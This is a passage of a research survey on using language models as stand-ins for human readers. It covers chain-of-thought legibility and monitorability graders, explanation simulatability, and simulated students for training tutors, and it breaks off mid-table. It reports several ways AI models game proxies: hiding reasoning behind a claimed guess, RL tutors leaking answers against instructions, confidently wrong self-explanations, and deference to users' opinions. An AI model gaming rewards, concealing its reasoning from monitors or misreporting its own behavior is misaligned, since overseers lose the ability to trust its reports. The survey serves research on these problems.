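In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before giving an answer, contains enough to recover that answer. They deleted the stated answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

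They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, and sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On a matrix task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate results. Sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. For many of the other tasks, the model apparently didn't need the written reasoning, since training it to answer directly worked about as well.

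Yu and colleagues then added a reward for sufficiency and for reasoning that affects the model's answer. Both measures improved and accuracy matched that of ordinary training, which suggests that the legibility tax is avoidable, at least on these puzzles. However, the reward targeted those same measures, and no people tried to follow the reasoning. A text can also pass the sufficiency test without containing every step, because GPT-4o-mini can fill in some of them.

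Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used even smaller models as readers. They gave models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and let them finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer excerpts. The strong model's score, called transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across excerpt lengths. A high score means that even part of the reasoning helps the small models solve the problem.

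Across 12 open models and more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (rank correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh in transfer utility. But Kimi K2 Thinking tied for third in accuracy and came first in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues also found that, among correct answers, the scores from three reward models were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Training on those reward models would therefore be unlikely to improve transfer utility.

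On competition mathematics, when another small model flagged reasoning as wrong, it was right more often if the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared after the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

No people took part, and the length of the reasoning is a reason to doubt that the ranking would hold for human readers. Longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. The model in second place wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. A person would need roughly a quarter of an hour to read that much, while OpenAI's contractors had 45 seconds. Roytburg and colleagues leave the comparison with human readers to future work.

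### AI graders and human ratings

A developer can also ask a large model directly whether a person could follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a prompt for this, intended to detect changes that would make it harder to monitor models for dangerous behavior. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the text from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

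The researchers applied the prompt to correct answers from five models on difficult benchmarks. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Differences between the studies may explain why these answers scored so well when OpenAI's experiment produced unreadable solutions. The researchers deliberately chose problems hard enough to require written reasoning, while Yu and colleagues found the vaguest reasoning on tasks a model could solve without it. The models and training methods also differed.

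The grader's accuracy is uncertain too. Emmons and colleagues first adjusted the prompt until it gave the expected scores on damaged versions of one chemistry solution. They then altered many more pieces of reasoning, for example by encoding the text, replacing words with nonsense or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as they should. These tests show that the grader detects severe damage, but the researchers had no group of readers to check whether a person can follow text that scores a 4.

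Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training objective because of Goodhart's law. On multiple-choice questions, their rules give reasoning full marks for coverage if it presents the answer as a random guess, since an honest guess has no hidden steps. A model trained on this score could learn to work out the answer without writing down its reasoning, then present the answer as a guess.

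Human ratings for one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1, are much less favorable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning about questions on the timing of events: R1's original text, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of that text, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it, and short accounts a program assembled from the relevant facts. Twenty-five people rated each kind after reading five examples.

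| Reasoning text | "Could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Explanation of R1's text | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Summary of R1's text | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Program's account | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The AI grader had given R1's reasoning 99.2% for legibility. The two results don't directly conflict, because the problems were different and the grader's instructions allowed verbose text and wrong turns. But a developer who relied on the grader would not learn that people find R1's reasoning tiring and a summary much easier to follow.

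Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of text to train smaller models. R1's original reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of four models, and the program's accounts were among the least useful. Text that works well for training models can therefore be unpleasant for people to read, just as synthetic route instructions could train navigation models but left people lost. The ratings measure only perceived understanding, and participants weren't asked to find errors, so the study can't show whether the texts they preferred are also easier to check.

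### Shorter proofs

Software checks every step of a formal proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so people don't have to verify it. They may still want to understand the proof, and RL can make that difficult. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI proof of a 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problem that runs to 4,357 lines, about 16 times as long as the ordinary written version.

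They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to simplify such proofs, with length as the proxy for simplicity. In the RL version, the reward is

(original length − new length) / original length

if Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the original, and zero otherwise. Cutting a 1,000-token proof to 400 earns 0.6, but one invalid step loses the whole reward. The researchers also trained a version on its own successful simplifications. At the end, they applied this version repeatedly, each time starting from the shortest valid proof so far. This reduced proofs by an average of 87% on a standard set of competition problems and 57% on a harder set. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

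Lean prevents the model from earning a reward by dropping a necessary step, as a summarizer rewarded for brevity might. But a shorter proof is not always easier to read. Replacing several steps with an automatic command can shorten a proof that Lean can still check, but a reader learns little from the command about why the theorem is true. The length measure also ignores comments, so a well-annotated proof scores the same as the same proof without them.

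Gu and colleagues report no test of whether people understand the shorter proofs better. They did measure how long Lean takes to check them, and length was a good proxy for that on average. Two-thirds of the proofs on the harder set ran more than 10% faster, but a few simplified proofs ran much slower than the originals, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. When the researchers selected proofs by computing effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared from the easier set. They could fix the proxy because they had measured running time directly, and nobody has yet measured readability directly.

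## Language models standing in for people who read explanations of AI behavior

The true reasons for a model's behavior are usually unknown, so a program can't check an explanation of that behavior the way it can check a worked solution against a known answer. Researchers therefore often test whether an explanation helps its reader predict the model's behavior in other cases. This property, called simulatability, is easy to score because researchers can run the model and see whether the reader was right.

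### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", a changed question called a counterfactual. If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

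GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers. Readers made a prediction only if the explanation implied one. For GPT-4's explanations of its answers to general-knowledge questions, precision was 81% to 84%. As a check, the researchers had models write explanations for answers they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training on human approval might not improve precision.

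Each explanation needed up to ten counterfactuals, and three people judged each counterfactual. To avoid this work, Chen and colleagues tried using language models as simulators in place of people. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Pair | General-knowledge questions | Choosing the better of two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.50 | 0.27 |
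| A person and GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, although people hardly agreed at all on the second task. The researchers used GPT-4 in place of people for that task and suggested that developers could use RL to optimize the simulator's score directly. However, they had measured agreement only on explanations from models that no one had trained to raise that score.

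### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turned the simulator's score into a training target. In their main experiments, they added a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The simulator read the model's reasoning and answer to the question with the cue, then predicted the model's answer to the counterfactual, which was the same question without the cue. If the model had chosen B only because of the remark, its reasoning had to reveal this for the simulator to predict the change.

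The basic score for a piece of reasoning is

F = 1 if the simulator predicts the counterfactual answer correctly, and 0 otherwise.

Hase and Potts also had a simulator make the prediction from the model's answer alone. Subtracting the score for this prediction from F gives 1 if the reasoning helped, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 if it made no difference. They used this difference to weight the training examples.

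Each round of training had the following steps:

1. The model answered both versions of each question.
2. The simulator scored the reasoning.
3. Where the simulator had failed, the model rewrote its own reasoning, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that let the simulator succeed.
4. Training made the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user without citing that opinion as a reason. After training, it gave the same answer but first wrote that eating the donut would normally count as unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Hase and Potts intended only to make the model's reasoning more open, and the training did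 that without making the model less deferential.

They measured the results with

√(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly left alone).

A simulator that never flags a cue scores zero. On four datasets, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points. On a set of logic problems, the simulator went from detecting 12% of cue-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method also worked on types of cue absent from training. It barely worked on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the score rose from 53% to 57%.

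The gains were much smaller with more general counterfactuals, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from the reasoning, since the simulator that saw only the answers improved too. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have mistaken the gain for better explanations.

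All the simulators in these experiments were language models, so it is unknown how much people's predictions would improve. The gain with cues would probably transfer to people, since a person can easily understand a statement that the model is deferring to the user. But a simulator's score doesn't account for the reader's effort. When Hase and Potts used RL without the rewriting step, the reasoning grew from 137 words to 187 on average. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words, and the score on unfamiliar cues was 81%, compared with 67% without it.

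### High scores without any explanation

A simulator can also predict a model's behavior without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. One classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. The simulators were four language models with 8 to 15 billion parameters. They predicted a classifier's output on 20 new texts after receiving 20 example texts labeled with its predictions, an explanation of the classifier, both, or neither.

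The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true category would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The score is

0.5 × (agreement where the classifier is right) + 0.5 × (agreement where it is wrong).

Even a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of the classifier's errors to score 0.7. The simulators were shown none of these errors. They were classifying the texts themselves, and many of the same texts were presumably hard for them too. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

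On film reviews, this shortcut produced poor scores. Given only the category names, the simulators identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half the reviews. They were clearly judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Explanations made little difference to the simulators' scores. Poché and colleagues tested lists of concepts from inside the classifier, measures of how much each word mattered, and written reasons for example predictions. For three of the four simulators, the concept lists generally added only one to three hundredths to the score, and the other kinds helped less or not at all. Telling a simulator to copy the classifier even when the simulator disagreed generally lowered the score.

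These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. But the clearest gains came when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. This suggests that simulators rely more on explanations when they can't easily do the task themselves.

The researchers' example of a classifier choosing between dentist, physician and surgeon shows how little the content of an explanation can matter. Two methods searched the classifier's internal activity for concepts and described each with a list of words. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for breaking data into a few main patterns. The other was a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The table shows the first concept each method displayed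 for each profession.

| Profession | SVD | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Evidence against: scholarship, Ph.D., professor, faculty | Evidence for: D.D.S., dentistry, teeth, board-certified |
| Physician | Evidence for: scholarship, Ph.D., professor, faculty | Evidence for: hematology/oncology, hospital/clinic, preventative |
| Surgeon | None | Evidence for: hospital/clinic, medical-surgical, therapeutic |

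The autoencoder's list looks far more informative, but simulators given either kind of explanation had the same average score, 0.712. If a biography mentions crowns and root canals, the simulator picks "dentist" with either list or with none, because it already associates this work with dentists. To predict an error, it would need information specific to the classifier, such as that the classifier labels anyone who works on mouths a dentist, including oral surgeons. The autoencoder's list gives at best a faint hint of that.

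People could take the same shortcut, because they also know what dentists do. Poché and colleagues didn't test people, so their results show a flaw in the measure but not whether simulators differ from people. Either way, the flaw matters to a developer who trains against the score, because a model learns very little about how to explain if good and bad explanations get almost the same reward.

### Hiding the names of the categories

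An obvious remedy is to replace "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" with labels such as Class_6, Class_19 and Class_25. With three anonymous labels and no examples or explanation, the simulator can only guess, and should score about 1/3. The score should then rise only if the explanation is useful.

An explanation can help the simulator merely by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that described the concept for each class with the name of that class. When the names were visible, this added no information, since the explanation for "surgeon" was "surgeon", and the average score changed by only 0.002 compared with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the simulator learns from the explanation that Class_6 means dentist, so it picks Class_6 when it reads about root canals. It still learns nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions or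 where the classifier goes wrong.

This empty explanation beat every real concept method, scoring 0.022 higher than the best of them, the sparse autoencoder, and 0.138 higher than no explanation. The autoencoder may have done well partly for the same reason, since "D.D.S., dentistry, teeth" identifies Class_6 almost as clearly as "dentist" does. SVD's academic words reveal much less. Banning category names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and descriptions can also reveal the labels.

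Nobody has trained a model to write explanations using this score as the reward. If someone did, the easiest way to score highly would be to name the hidden category. Such an explanation would be readable and true, unlike the private codes that speakers developed with their listeners in the picture games, but it would be useless to anyone who already knew the names.

### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

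Poché and colleagues found that explanations slightly raised the scores of three simulators but lowered those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect this was because the model was less capable. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which explanations helped the weakest simulators and harmed the strongest.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built an AI investigator that looks for odd behavior in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that generates a random number. It wrote that the results would run from 2 to 9, when they run from 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts,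 so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on the investigator's reports about the models' behavior, and the models learned to explain their behavior in similar reports. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change the behavior. Before fine-tuning, the models' explanations did not help the simulators. Afterwards, the explanations improved the weakest simulators' predictions but made the strongest simulators' predictions worse.

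The trained models had learned to give confident, specific causes that were often wrong. In a separate test, users asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and stated their own opinion. The trained 8-billion-parameter model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model was better at telling these cases apart, at 61% and 31%.

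An unreliable explanation would help only weak simulators. Suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time, and every simulator follows them. A weak simulator that would have been right 55% of the time from the conversation alone gains 10 percentage points, while a strong one that would have been right 80% of the time loses 15.

This is a serious problem for a developer who uses a single simulator as the reward. Training with a weak simulator could reinforce explanations that mislead a strong one. It is also unclear which simulator is closest to the intended reader. A newcomer might benefit from an explanation that would mislead an expert, and the most capable simulator is not necessarily the most humanlike. Verifier size was similarly important in the mathematics experiments.

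The confident mistakes came from imitating reports, not from exploiting a simulator, because Karvonen and colleagues did not use a simulator's score as a reward. They also trained models to say whether an edit would change the models' behavior, without explaining why. This consistently improved the models' predictions, even on a new source of conversations. The models could therefore learn to predict their own behavior, even though training them to explain it gave mixed results.

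### A more positive result

Explanations do help simulators in some settings. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and several Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. The models read short profiles, made a yes-or-no decision about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted the original model's decision on a profile that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation.

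Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, for example, the result is 0.07/0.25 = 28%. For the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%, corresponding to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 points. Changing the group of simulators did not alter the conclusion.

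Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of their tasks. A decision about a heart patient depends on a few listed features, so an explanation that names the important ones is likely to apply to the next patient. Karvonen and colleagues chose unusual behavior in open-ended conversations, where the cause may be as obscure as the name of an input in a piece of code.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had reached the same decision. The original explanations did better, but only by 2 to 4 points on their measure. GPT-5 models, for example, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. A writer with no access to the model's reasoning could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would make that decision,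 and a little from the model's knowledge of itself.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Using several simulators would not have exposed the problem, because a reader who took the stated principle seriously would also have predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose to continue.

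Mayne and colleagues suggest that their measure could be used as a training incentive. Subtracting the accuracy achieved without an explanation would remove the reward for only solving the task, but not the reward for leaking hidden labels. They tested no human readers.

### People and LLM judges compared

Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of general-knowledge questions, before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. Two LLM judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, did a similar task with a larger set of questions.

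The volunteers' accuracy rose by 2 points, while the judges' rose by about 30 for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the volunteers had to guess every time, whereas the judges could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as wrong. The table compares the volunteers with GPT-4.1, using averages of the published results for GPT-4's explanations.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
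|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 61% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1: willing to answer | 65% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1: correct, counting refusals as wrong | 55% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1: correct when it answered | 84% | 87% |

Much of GPT-4.1's improvement came from answering more questions. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 81%, a gain of 9 points instead of 17, but still well above the volunteers' gain. These averages are rough because a few of the published figures are inconsistent. In one case, they show the judge getting more questions right than it answered.

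People and judges also benefited on different questions. When the changed question included extra background facts, people gained 6 points and GPT-4.1 gained only 1 or 2. When a language model had written the changed question freely, GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 20 points and people gained almost nothing. Automated tests often use the second kind of question, so they could greatly overstate the benefit to people. However, the human results include only about 100 predictions for each type of question, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

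On individual questions, GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as the volunteers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The stronger GPT-4.1 matched them slightly less often, about 57% of the time. Agreement was highest when the question added background facts and generally lowest when it changed a premise, such as asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if they were reshaped to the right size and weight. Hong and Roth don't report how often two volunteers agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how much better a model could have done.

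The explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of this may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but Google's study of simplified texts found a similar pattern, where confidence rose in subjects with no notable gain in comprehension. An explanation could also lead someone to change a correct guess to a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

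### Safeguards for the simulator's score

Poché and colleagues recommend several checks for automated tests of explanations, and developers who train on scores from these tests need the same checks. One is to include many cases where the explained model is wrong. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a simulator that predicts its outputs by solving the task scores 95%, which leaves almost no room for an explanation to help. When half the cases are errors, that simulator scores 50%. Hase and Potts similarly kept only the general counterfactuals where the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer.

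Another check is to score an explanation that only leaks the labels. If it beats the real explanations, its score reflects something other than insight into the model. Poché and colleagues also advise choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, which simulators can't easily solve from general knowledge, and repeating the test enough times to distinguish small gains from noise.

Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators and reporting the results for each one. Karvonen and colleagues found gains for weak simulators and losses for strong ones, which could cancel out in an average. A developer could instead reward an explanation only if it helps some simulators and harms none, though nobody has tested this. Poché and colleagues also advise favoring more capable simulators. That makes sense for detecting whether an explanation contains useful information, but it is more doubtful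 for predicting what people will learn from it, because GPT-4.1 matched the volunteers no better than GPT-3.5 did.

A test with people needs to be large to detect gains as small as the volunteers'. Reliably detecting a rise from 61% to 63% would take about 9,000 predictions with explanations and 9,000 without, if different people made each set. Hong and Roth had about 700 of each, made by the same people. Using the same people reduces the number needed, but researchers then have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the question again.

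## Simulated students used to train tutors

A tutor's explanations should leave the student able to solve the problem alone, and ideally to solve similar problems later. Most training rewards language models for solving problems themselves, which prepares them poorly for teaching because a tutor often has to hold back the answer. Developers would rather reward a tutor for what its students learn, but doing this with real students would put thousands of them through conversations with a half-trained tutor. Developers therefore often have another language model play the student.

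### Rewarding the tutor for the student's answers

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a math tutor with 7 billion parameters this way. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and they chose problems it solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. The two models held eight conversations of up to 16 turns about each problem. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times, and the basic reward was its share of correct answers. RL then made the tutor more likely to produce the messages it had written in conversations that scored above the average for that problem.

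The simulated student doesn't learn in the ordinary sense, because its weights never change. It answers with the whole conversation still in its input, so it can simply copy an answer that the tutor has stated. Researchers call this answer leakage. To discourage it, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the reward

R = S − λ(1 − P),

where S is the student's share of correct answers and λ sets the size of the penalty. P is 1 if a panel of LLM judgments unanimously accepts the conversation as helpful and free of leaks, and 0 otherwise.

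Suppose the student succeeds 60% of the time after good hints and every time after being told the answer. Without a penalty, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.6. If the judges catch every leak, hinting earns more once λ exceeds 0.4. If they catch only half, λ has to exceed 0.8. The table shows the results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (points) | Conversations with a leaked answer |
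|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to state the solution or to reduce the problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", despite a prompt prohibiting both. A moderate penalty removed most of the leakage and lowered success by only about 5 points, so the simulated student seldom needed to be told the answer outright. The tutor might also have learned to leak in ways that judges miss. A model from a different family counted the leaks in the test, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

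The right setting for real students is unknown. Google's specialized tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 leaked answers in 0.9% of conversations, but raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much. A person who struggles with a problem for longer might still learn more, and this score wouldn't measure that. They did not test their tutors with real students, and they note that a later test on related material would be a proper measure of learning.

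### Knowledge tracing, the older proxy

Long before language models could hold a conversation, researchers trained teaching systems against a much simpler model of the student. Knowledge tracing uses a student's record of right and wrong answers to predict whether the next answer will be right. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, the best-known version, the student either has or hasn't learned a skill, and

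P(right answer) = K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g.

K is the estimated probability that the student has learned the skill, s is the chance that a student who has learned it slips and answers wrong, and g is the chance that a student who hasn't learned it guesses right. If K = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. A right answer raises K to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08. The model then raises K a little to account for what the student learned from the practice.

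A developer can train a teaching policy on this model by having the policy choose an exercise, drawing a simulated answer from the predicted probability, updating K and repeating. *RLTutor* (2021) describes a system of this kind, which learns from a knowledge-tracing model because RL needs more interactions than real students can supply. Anything the model omits is also missing from the policy's training. The basic Bayesian version has no forgetting, for example, so training on it does not reward a policy for scheduling reviews of old material.

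Policies of this general type have worked fairly well with people. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed RL teaching policies that researchers had tried on students. Over half of the policies beat every baseline they were compared with, according to a later survey, *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*. RL worked best when the designers constrained it with theories from psychology and the learning sciences. The reviewers also recommend checking a policy in ways that don't depend heavily on one student model, since all such models are limited.

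Although over half of the policies clearly helped, many did not, and some of the successes may have been easy to achieve. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the earlier experiments they examined on choosing exercises changed several things at once or used weak baselines.

Knowledge tracing also can't take a tutor's writing as input. It can help a system choose the next exercise, but it can't be used to reward one explanation over another. A simulated student that reads and replies is attractive because it could provide that reward.

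### How closely simulated students match real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. It uses 1,911 online chats in which trained human tutors helped middle school students with multiple-choice math problems. A simulator received a real conversation up to some point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message.

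They used seven measures:

- **Type of move:** whether both messages do the same kind of thing, such as giving a math answer, asking for information or acknowledging the tutor.
- **Correctness:** whether both answers are right or both are wrong.
- **Error:** where the real student was wrong, whether the simulated one made the same mistake.
- **Knowledge:** whether a knowledge-tracing model changes its estimate of the student's skills by a similar amount after either message.
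- **Meaning:** how similar the messages are when a model converts each to a list of numbers.
- **Wording:** how far the words overlap.
- **Tutor's reply:** how probable the real tutor's next message is after the simulated one, according to a model trained on tutors' messages.

The table compares three simulators. The first is GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. The second is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on real students' messages and then trained further to favor messages with a higher average score on these measures. The third is GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the real student behaved in that conversation, information no simulator would have in practice.

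| Measure | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of move | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Correctness | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Error | 2% | 5% | 19% |
| Knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Wording (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Tutor's reply (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning on real messages helped more than using a much larger model. The prompted simulators asked for information too often, rarely made small talk and wrote like language models. When a tutor asked whether one student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while a prompted GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." The fine-tuned model's messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for real students, and it wrote in much the same way for every student.

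Prompted GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the fine-tuned model at matching whether students answered correctly, but only because it almost always answered correctly and real students were right more often than wrong. Simulated patients also knew too much, which made them too good at describing their symptoms.

Its simple prompt was nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had given their simulated student. Their student was a weaker model working on problems it often got wrong, so it probably made more mistakes than GPT-4.1 did, though they may not have been the mistakes children make.

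### Why the student's errors matter

Apart from the simulator with the summary, no method reproduced the real student's error in more than about 8% of cases. For training a tutor, this is the most worrying of the seven results. Suppose two students are asked to expand 3(x + 5). One multiplies only the first term and writes 3x + 5, and the other adds 3 and 5 and writes 3x + 8. Both make the same type of move and both are wrong, but they need different help. If the simulator makes one mistake where the real student would make the other, the tutor learns to give the wrong help. If the simulator writes the correct answer, 3x + 15, the tutor gets no practice at finding a misunderstanding.

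A simulated student that corrects itself after almost any hint also makes the reward less useful, because the tutor can usually get a high reward without working out what went wrong. Simulated patients who understand nearly everything would cause the same problem.

However, the 8% should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because a real student might make a different slip on another day, and experienced tutors might not predict the exact error either. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the highest achievable score. The measure also doesn't test whether a simulator makes a realistic mix of errors, which could make it useful for training even if it put them in the wrong conversations.

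The scores were also low when people, rather than an LLM judge, compared the errors. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring math checked a sample of 190 student turns, all from later in the conversations. They found that the fine-tuned model reproduced the error in 6% of cases, the prompted one in 4% and the one with the summary in 24%.

Training directly on the measures raised the average score of the fine-tuned models, but the share of matching errors fell from 6.6% to 5.3% for the larger model and from 8.2% to 5.8% for the smaller. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that the models produced too few matching errors for the training to reinforce. They also warn that a simulator trained on LLM-scored measures can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring, and they recommend expert checks whenever developers train simulators this way.

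### Simulators trained on individual students

A model of the average student can't reproduce one student's habits, and most students leave too few records to train a model of their own. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on the pooled records of many learners, then made a separate copy for each of 60 people and trained it further on that person's records. The study covered chess, English writing and math.

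In chess, the individual simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history. A specialized chess model that uses only the player's rating reached 45%. The lead over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in math, where the simulators predicted a student's answer 64% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 61% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrected a mistake after reading guidance. In chess, StudentSim did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This score compares the simulator's new move with the best move rather than with a real player's response to the guidance. No real responses existed for chess or math, because a language model wrote the guidance for the study. A simulator that always corrected itself would get a perfect score, although real students often misunderstand or ignore advice.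 The measure could therefore favor simulated students that are too easy to teach, which make a tutor look good.

They then used the pooled chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor received a position and a real player's bad move and wrote guidance, and the simulator then chose a new move. A chess program measured how much better the new move was, and this improvement was the main part of the reward. Eight competitive chess players compared the trained tutor with the same tutor before RL and with a tutor trained using GPT-5.4 as the student, producing 74 sets of ratings.

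| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
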